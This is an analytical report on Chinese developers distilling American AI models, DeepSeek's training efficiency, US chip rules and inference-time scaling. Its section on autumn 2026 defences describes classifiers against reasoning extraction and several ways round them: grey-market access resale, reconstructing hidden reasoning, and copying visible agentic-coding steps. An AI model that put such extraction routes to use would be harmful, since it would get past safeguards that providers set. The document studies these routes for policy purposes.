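Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. It found that distillation in China had spread from university experiments into mainstream industrial use. Some companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then reuse it.

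In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects used small data sets or produced small models, so they provide little evidence of how much distilled text went into flagship models such as Kimi K3.

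### Interests and denials

The accusers have a commercial interest, because they charge high prices for their models and Chinese developers offer cheaper ones. Anthropic also campaigns for new rules, and argues in a policy paper that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of chip controls. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the Chinese AI newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports that Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation really contributes before they restrict access to models.

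According to the article in Hindustan Times, Anthropic's countermeasures may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, so the company seems to believe its own account. But it could reasonably accept that loss to protect its products even if distillation explained only a small part of Chinese progress.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In July it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But a new architecture doesn't rule out distilled training data. In November a person familiar with the company told Reuters that the American safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development, and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

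Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Distillation itself is legal, and American companies do it with their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use. Some Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

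The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This doesn't show how much their developers distilled, because a model could also pick up such habits from chatbot conversations that people post online.

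### How the Institute for Progress gets to half the gap

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that equated a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead, estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, according to ChinaTalk. IFP based this estimate on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Chinese developers would gain the same amount from four times as many chips, because two fourfold increases make a 16-fold increase. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

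This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 13 months could easily be too high or too low. If both sides have equally good methods, the lead that compute alone should give is

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute advantage) ÷ ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so that effective compute grows 15x. A 16-fold advantage is then worth 12 × 2.77 ÷ 2.71, or about 12 months, which is close to IFP's figure. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and so do estimates of the compute advantage. In August IFP itself used a figure of about 10x, in a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

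| Efficiency gain per year | Lead from 10x the compute | Lead from 16x the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 14 months |
| 3x | 10 months | 12 months |
| 6x | 8 months | 10 months |

With an actual lag of seven months, these figures imply that everything that helps the Chinese developers catch up has together shortened the lag by between one and seven months. If the lag also includes the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models, the reduction is at most about five months.

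Distillation is only one of the ways trailing developers benefit from a leader's work. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Trailing developers can adopt methods the leader has proven, and can wait a few months to buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less money. Spies may also steal secrets or even a model's parameters. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in all, and estimates that without drafting they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

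If distillation alone recovers 6.5 months and the other kinds of drafting also help, Chinese developers working entirely on their own would have to trail by more than 13 months. That is plausible, because a developer with more compute for experiments should also find better methods. But then subtracting the observed lag from a lead based on compute alone doesn't give the effect of distillation, so the estimate depends heavily on the evidence from R1.

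### What the R1 experiments can support

Ho found that distillation saved several-fold in compute for DeepSeek's student models in science but far more in mathematics, so no single figure describes the saving. A fourfold saving fits the science result but is far below the mathematics one. It seems a sensible estimate for general capability, though this is a judgement.

The experiments also differ from the situation of a Chinese developer that wants to copy Claude. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its complete reasoning traces, whereas outsiders usually see only answers and summaries, so the experiments would overstate what an outsider could gain. But DeepSeek used only 800,000 examples and gave its students no reinforcement learning afterwards. A developer that used far more text and then trained its model further could gain more than the students did.

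Distillation may also save more compute now than it did when DeepSeek made R1. Fist and colleagues point out that it lets a developer skip some of the expensive reinforcement learning that the leaders have to do. SemiAnalysis projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will use 55% of their compute for post-training and 7% for pre-training by late 2026. If distillation replaced all the post-training and a developer that was behind still needed everything else, it would need 45% of the total compute, a saving of 2.2x. Counting only the two training stages, it would need 7 of every 62 units of compute, a saving of almost 9x. A fourfold saving falls between these two figures, each of which is an upper limit under its own assumptions because even a developer with plenty of distilled text still needs reinforcement learning.

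By IFP's conversion, a twofold saving would equal a little over three months and an eightfold saving almost ten months. The evidence from R1 is consistent with any saving in that range.

Ho reaches a similar conclusion from a broader set of cases. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. He also thinks OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, while performing only slightly worse on many tests. He tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. If so, it would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

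Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a somewhat lower figure. He told The Economist that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Economist puts the gap at three to six months.

| Estimate | Effect of distillation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 6.5 months | Compute advantage and experiments such as those with R1 |
| Fist and colleagues | about 7 months | An estimate from the American AI industry |
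| Khan, in Hindustan Times | just under 3 to 6 months | His own estimate |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | about 5 to 8 months, if "several-fold" means 3x to 6x | R1, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. IFP published the report by Fist and colleagues, who include Khan. The industry estimate in that report appears to come from Anthropic, which is also the main accuser. Ho works separately from them but uses the same R1 experiments as IFP, and converting his guess into months relies on IFP's rate. Three to six months seems a reasonable range for distillation alone, because the higher estimates leave little room for the other ways Chinese developers benefit from American progress.

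All these estimates treat benchmark scores as a fair measure of what a distilled model can do. The White House disputed this in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, reported by the think tank CNAS (2026), which accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation and said the resulting models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. If the White House is right, distillation has narrowed the gap in scores more than the gap in useful ability.

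### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. They also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had exposed the reasoning to Chinese firms. Anthropic has also started charging for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences. Anthropic's figure, unlike OpenAI's, describes actual traffic, but the company can count only the harvesting it recognises, so some of the reported drop may reflect campaigns that are better disguised.

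Even a cut of this size could leave a useful amount of data. Before it, the five firms were collecting about 36 million messages a month. After a 90% cut they would still collect 3.6 million a month, and in about a week they would have as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples for its student models. After a 99% cut, this would take a little over two months. The exchanges would be less informative than DeepSeek's examples, though, because they would no longer include full reasoning.

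A November Reuters report in The Business Times suggests that the defences have had some effect. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not yet done so. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Another said that safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development, but didn't say by how much. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is also having difficulty.

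Since 19 November, a new American rule has required a licence from anyone who offers Chinese companies large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speeds assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule affects any Chinese developer that wants to rent enough computing for a run that large. Operators already providing such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.

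The timing helps separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the rule. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and the person who blamed the safeguards for part of that delay expected the rule to cause a further one. Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but losing rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributes Z.ai's delay to reduced access to chips, without separating the two effects.

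At Moonshot, the large delay would come from losing access to chips. The company has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then appear around mid-2027 instead of in January. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe. The company is unusually exposed because it prefers overseas providers. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

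Only a small delay can therefore be clearly attributed to the defences: part of a missed release date at one company and an unspecified slowdown at another. The evidence also comes from anonymous sources. Z.ai has continued developing models, and in November it released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models about three or four times as large.

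This doesn't refute the estimate of 6.5 months, because a few months is too short a time to test it. The lag in release dates can grow by at most one month per month. If Chinese progress had stopped at the beginning of September, the lag would have grown by only three months by the end of November. If the loss of distillation had halved the speed of progress, the lag would have grown by a month and a half, which is less than the usual disagreement between measurements.

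Chinese developers still have the answers they collected earlier for distillation, and Moonshot has found other models to distil from. They were also catching up before the defences were introduced. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute, which NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes, found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap clearly widened in 2027, that would be better evidence of the defences' effect than the delays so far, but the chip rule would probably account for part of the change.

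Fist and colleagues also point out that the two restrictions reinforce each other. If a shortage of chips keeps Chinese models small, each distilled answer will improve them less. Dividing the delay into one part for chips and another for distillation would leave out this interaction.

### Why the defences may not last

Anthropic expects people to find ways around its safeguards. ChinaTalk, drawing on the work of Zilan Qian, reports that China has a large grey market in access to Claude through intermediaries abroad, and that some sellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. A developer that buys this data doesn't need to contact Anthropic. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly, even though the text was not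 the teacher's real reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning works less well for agentic coding than for mathematics. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, the model has to send the programmer's computer instructions about which files to change and which tests to run. Anthropic can hide the reasoning behind these steps, but the steps stay visible. Another AI developer can run tests to check whether the code works, train its own model on the successful examples, and then use reinforcement learning to improve that model further.

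This weakness matters because the largest campaigns mainly targeted coding. MiniMax and Alibaba concentrated on it, and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, collected its customers' coding sessions. ChinaTalk also thinks coding is where Chinese models are closest to American ones. A model that programs well can help with AI research, so a laggard that copied only this skill could still use it to improve the rest of its model.

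The defences also depend on every leading developer adopting them. If Anthropic and OpenAI protect their models but Google and Meta don't, a laggard can distil from Google's or Meta's models instead and lose only the difference in quality. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US government help the industry agree on minimum safeguards and assure companies they can share information about distillers without breaking competition law. Stricter limits on who can use a model would work better but would turn away more paying customers. A company that already stands to lose 5 to 7% of its revenue may hesitate to go further, particularly if its competitors don't.

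### Why ByteDance gave up distillation

Some Chinese executives and researchers have their own reasons to avoid distillation. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI division that it could no longer distil outside models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost, in a report translated by AI Under Heaven, gave another reason. It paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do, so it could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let it pull ahead.

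Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, though he didn't say how far. His admission supports the view that distillation makes a difference, and unlike Anthropic he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effect. ByteDance can afford to offer weaker models for a time because it earns money from other businesses, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai depend much more on having a competitive model now. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distil Claude because they are short of chips and good data, and distilling is faster than building their own infrastructure.

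Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, had raised a similar concern in July 2024, when he said that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 also warned that relying on distillation could stifle innovation. According to the Hindustan Times article, others at Chinese laboratories fear that AI systems able to build their own successors will require infrastructure that companies which mainly distil won't have.

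The same article suggests that American companies may regret cutting off their competitors. A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude has to build its own practice tasks and do more of its own reinforcement learning. That would slow it down at first, as ByteDance's experience suggests, but make it less dependent on new American models.

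## What DeepSeek shows about catching up with few chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that makes up for a shortage of chips with better methods. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model, and reported a training cost of under $6 million. R1 followed a month later and matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. If efficiency can replace compute that easily, limits on compute will not hold back a capable developer that is behind for long. DeepSeek publishes enough detail to check this, and its later results show whether the early success lasted.

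### How DeepSeek saves computation, time and memory

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers contain separate blocks of parameters called experts. In each of these layers, a router sends each token to the eight experts it scores as most suitable. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training therefore takes about an eighteenth of the FLOP it would take if every token used every parameter. The real gain is smaller, because a model that did use all its parameters for every token could match V3 with far fewer than 671 billion.

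This design wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same experts, since the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software lowers the bias for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

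Tokens also have to travel between the chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and V3 needed about as much time for communication as for computation. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips could compute and exchange data at the same time. Overlapping all the communication with computation could roughly halve the training time, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

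DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so if the software scales a large table of numbers to fit one extreme value, it may round many small values to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Long sums were also inaccurate, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In one test, this led to errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

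Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model generates text. An ordinary Transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each of its parallel attention heads. V3 instead stores a short compressed vector for each token, plus a small one for its position, and reconstructs the keys and values from them. For example, a layer with 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value would normally store 32,768 numbers per token. If the two vectors have 576 numbers in total, they take up about 57 times less memory. The same chips can then serve more users or handle longer texts.

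For R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and this network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need it. The model answers each question 16 times, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

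Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test on a small model in which PPO did almost as well as GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

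V4, from April 2026, uses sparse attention to process long texts with less computation. An ordinary Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through most of the larger model, V4-Pro. The first kind merges every four tokens into an entry, quickly scores the entries and attends only to the 1,024 with the highest scores. The second merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind therefore attends to 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and the second attends to all of its roughly 7,800. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them.

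At that length, V4-Pro uses 27% of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 used, and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens. V3.2 already used a simpler form of sparse attention. The savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention is only a small part of the work.

| Method | What it saves | Size of the saving | Fewer FLOP in a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Computation per token | Up to 18x, compared with using all parameters | Yes |
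| Overlapping communication | Waiting time | Up to half the training time | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and memory | Up to 2x faster | No |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when writing | 57x in the example | No |
| GRPO | A second network in reinforcement learning | Up to one model of similar size | Yes, in post-training |
| Sparse attention | Computation and memory for long texts | 73% of FLOP and 90% of memory at a million tokens | Yes, with long texts |

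A developer short of chips benefits from different savings than one limited by a cap on the size of training runs. Doubling the speed of arithmetic lets a developer with few chips finish a run in half the time, but the run uses as many FLOP as before, so a developer at the cap gains no capability from it. Several of DeepSeek's best-known improvements are of this kind, so they would help a laggard only until it reached the cap.

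### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, excluding the building and the network. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that a developer may spend ten times as much on research computing as on its final runs. If DeepSeek did the same, its research computing for V3 would have been worth about $56 million.

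V3's post-training was cheap partly because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series as a teacher. The $5.576 million doesn't include the cost of training that teacher. Training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, on top of the cost of the V3 base model. That figure leaves out trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips.

The number of FLOP follows from the parameters in use and the 14.8 trillion training tokens:

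6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the training run's total compute by the reported 2.664 million chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, about a third of the peak speed assumed in the earlier examples. That is a normal rate for a large run, so the reported hours are plausible. This check relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens, which outsiders can't verify.

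At the same speed, the extension to longer texts and R1's training would bring the total to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is slightly higher, at 4 × 10²⁴. Its more speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much.

So the $5.6 million figure is credible as the cost of one training run, but it doesn't show that a new company could have built V3 for that amount. Comparing it with an American company's whole research budget exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage.

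### How much of the saving was on trend

Methods improve every year, so the question is whether DeepSeek saved more than its delay would predict.

R1 came four months after OpenAI announced o1. But OpenAI probably built o1 on an existing base model, in which case much of o1's compute went into an older run. If that base was about as old as GPT-4o, from May 2024, the lag was eight months. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4, which took 6.4 times as much compute to train.

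| Efficiency gain per year | Expected saving after 4 months (o1 to R1) | After 8 months (GPT-4o to R1) | After 21 months (GPT-4 to V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 6.8x |
| 6x | 1.8x | 3.3x | 23x |
| 10x | 2.2x | 4.6x | 56x |
| 20x | 2.7x | 7.4x | 190x |
| **Estimated saving** | **10x** | **10x** | **6.4x, for a better model** |

R1's tenfold saving over eight months is a rate of about 32x a year, which is high but within the 2x to 200x that Scher considered likely. Measured from o1's announcement, the same saving took four months, which would be an extraordinary 1,000x a year. At 10x a year, the central catch-up rate used earlier, ordinary progress over eight months would explain a factor of 4.6 and leave a factor of about two. Epoch AI's estimate for o1 could easily be wrong by that much.

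The comparison with GPT-4 fits a rate of 3x a year almost exactly, but V3 is also better than GPT-4, so the true rate must have been higher. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat even the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on most benchmarks, scoring 59% to GPT-4o's 50% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

R1 also didn't match o1 at everything. It was slightly ahead on mathematics, but it scored 30% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with o1's 47%. It also trailed o1 by 53% to 62% on Aider, a test of editing code. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using the model from China. A tenfold saving therefore fairly describes R1's mathematics and contest programming, but is too generous for its general ability.

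DeepSeek's methods were partly new. It had already tested its mixture-of-experts design and multi-head latent attention in V2. For V3, it added the new way of balancing experts and, by its own account, was the first to show that 8-bit training works in an extremely large model. For V4, it adopted the Muon optimiser and modified a technique for passing information between layers, both of which other researchers had developed. On this evidence, DeepSeek is a very good engineering company that moved somewhat faster than the trend but still needed compute.

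### V4 and the record to late 2026

DeepSeek later used more compute. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the same formula takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters of V3's total.

Comparing the two with V3.2, which has the same number of parameters as V3, gives a rough idea of what better methods and more compute each contributed. The scores are for the base models, before post-training, and come from DeepSeek's own tests.

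| Base model | Active parameters | Total parameters | MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 68.3 | 30.1 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 73.5 | 55.2 |

V4-Flash outscores V3.2 with about a third of the active parameters, so DeepSeek's methods and data clearly improved. But it gained only two points on factual recall. V4-Pro, from the same generation, took four times the compute of V4-Flash and scored 25 points higher on factual recall. A laggard that relies on efficiency alone could evidently stay far behind in knowledge even if its models reason well.

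V3's training had gone smoothly, but the larger V4 run had sudden jumps in the loss, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It found two remedies that worked, but didn't fully understand why. A developer with few chips doesn't have the compute to repeat many failed runs, so problems like these may limit how quickly it can scale up.

DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, while CAISI, an independent evaluator, estimated eight months. CAISI found V4-Pro nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but V4-Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs into other languages, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. On CAISI's combined scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that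 V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

Other observers were also unimpressed. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* ranks the model first among Chinese open models but says it probably lags further behind than DeepSeek admits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* finds no evidence that the gap is shrinking. It cites estimates that the United States leads by roughly seven months and says the lead may be growing. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) questions whether V4 beats its best Chinese rivals.

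V4's low running costs are less unusual than they seem. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 749 on CAISI's scale. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much computation each model uses. But the comparison suggests that an American company can be about as efficient as DeepSeek when it builds a model of similar ability.

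DeepSeek did better at the end of July, when it replaced the preview of V4-Flash with a further-tuned version of the same size. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, this version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not OpenAI's strongest model.

Efficiency seems to have kept DeepSeek within months of the leaders without letting it catch up. R1 appeared four months after o1, while V4-Pro was eight months behind by CAISI's measure. The leaders' faster growth in compute could explain the four extra months. Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek's largest run grew threefold in 16 months. At 5x a year, the leaders' largest runs would have grown 8.5-fold, increasing their compute advantage by a factor of 2.9. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that factor equals 4.7 months of growth. The close match is partly luck, since the two lags come from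 different kinds of comparison and the leaders' runs haven't grown steadily.

### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek has also tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Trivium China reports that V4 works more closely with Chinese chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method of overlapping communication and computation that DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap. Some time-critical work, including generating answers during reinforcement learning, became almost twice as fast.

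These tests concern running a model, which is easier than pre-training one, so they don't show that DeepSeek could complete a training run of V4-Pro's size on Huawei chips. Still, if DeepSeek used Huawei chips to serve customers, it could keep more of its Nvidia chips for training. The published code for the new method is written for Nvidia chips, which suggests that they still matter a great deal to the company.

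### Chip limits compared with a freeze

On one reading, DeepSeek proves that limits on compute are weak. American export rules denied it the best chips, yet it came close to matching o1 within months, using a cluster that any large technology company could afford. A government that wanted to hold back such a developer would have to restrict much more than the largest training runs.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy and a co-author of Epoch AI's guide to training compute, replies that one good model does not offset a smaller stock of chips. V3's pre-training used 2,048 chips for 54 days. A competitor with 16 times as many could train 16 such models in that time, or train one and use the other chips to run experiments and serve customers. It can also apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers to its larger stock.

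Heim's reply is convincing if the two sides are competing over how much AI work they can do. It is less reassuring to a government that fears one particular ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon. A single model with that ability is enough, so the lagging side's chip shortage matters only if it delays that model.

Neither argument settles what would happen under a freeze, because chip limits held back DeepSeek but left the American companies free to build larger models. A joint freeze would stop the leaders' runs from growing, while a laggard below the cap could still expand its own. DeepSeek's threefold increase by April 2026 was too small to keep pace, but if American runs had stopped growing in December 2024, it would have been worth almost five months of catching up at the same conversion rate.

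But DeepSeek also benefited from the leaders' continued progress, since it could follow o1's example and, American companies allege, train on their models' outputs. During a freeze, the leaders would produce fewer new models to learn from, so DeepSeek might have improved more slowly than it has since 2024. This matters less for matching existing models than for surpassing them.

The level of the cap also matters. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2025 would have barred OpenAI from repeating a run of o1's estimated size. By the simple formula, V3 would have fitted easily under the limit and V4-Pro just barely. That formula omits post-training and the extra attention computation for long texts, so a strict count might have put V4-Pro over the limit. OpenAI could have used DeepSeek's published methods under the same cap, and the 10,000-chip data centre from the earlier examples could have completed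 a run of V4-Pro's size in four weeks.

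## What more inference compute and further tuning can add without a new large run

Under a cap on the size of training runs, owners of finished models could still run them for longer on each task, let them try several times, give them tools and better software, or tune them in small training runs. Both sides would have these options from the first day of a freeze, and none requires a stronger model to copy. The gains would depend mostly on how easily someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and on how much computing the owner can use for each task.

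### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

The simplest method is to let a reasoning model write more before it answers. Ten times as much reasoning uses at least ten times as much computation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, a way to control how long the model s1-32B reasons. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. The software can also insert the marker early to save computation. On difficult reasoning problems, s1-32B did better the longer it worked.

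These gains tend to shrink as a model thinks for longer. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, plots the same model's scores at different reasoning levels, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that the line typically flattens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model following a single line of reasoning can recover from an early mistake only by noticing and correcting it, because it has no alternative to fall back on.

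Starting again from scratch avoids that problem. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

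A model that is a tenth as likely to succeed on each attempt needs about ten times as many attempts, but one that lacks a necessary fact may fail every time.

The extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer. Picking at random from 100 answers by the 5% model still gives a correct one 5% of the time. Programmers can run tests on code, and software can check a formal proof line by line, but few other tasks have checks as good as these. Suppose a checking program accepts every correct answer and also 2% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the 5% model produces 50 correct answers and 19 wrong ones that pass, so an answer picked at random from those that pass is right 72% of the time. For the 0.5% model, 5 correct answers and about 20 wrong ones pass, so the figure is 20%. A flawed check therefore hurts the weaker model more, and further attempts don't raise either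 figure.

Without a program to check answers, the developer can generate many and submit the most common one. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, more attempts make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen. The developer can also have a second model score the answers. Hariri and colleagues warn that the more answers there are, the more likely it is that the scorer has overrated the top one. Accuracy can then fall as the number of attempts rises. Using a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

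Search methods score unfinished answers, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. This saves computation but may discard a good answer that started badly.

### How much training compute these methods can replace

The standard estimates of how much inference compute it takes to make up for less training compute predate the first reasoning models. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) combined published results on programming, mathematics and image recognition with their own tests on the board game Hex. They estimated how much more inference compute models of that time, such as GPT-4, would need to match models trained with more compute.

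| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10x to 100x | about 10x |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100x to 1,000x | about 100x |
| Tasks with cheap checks and unlimited attempts | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x |

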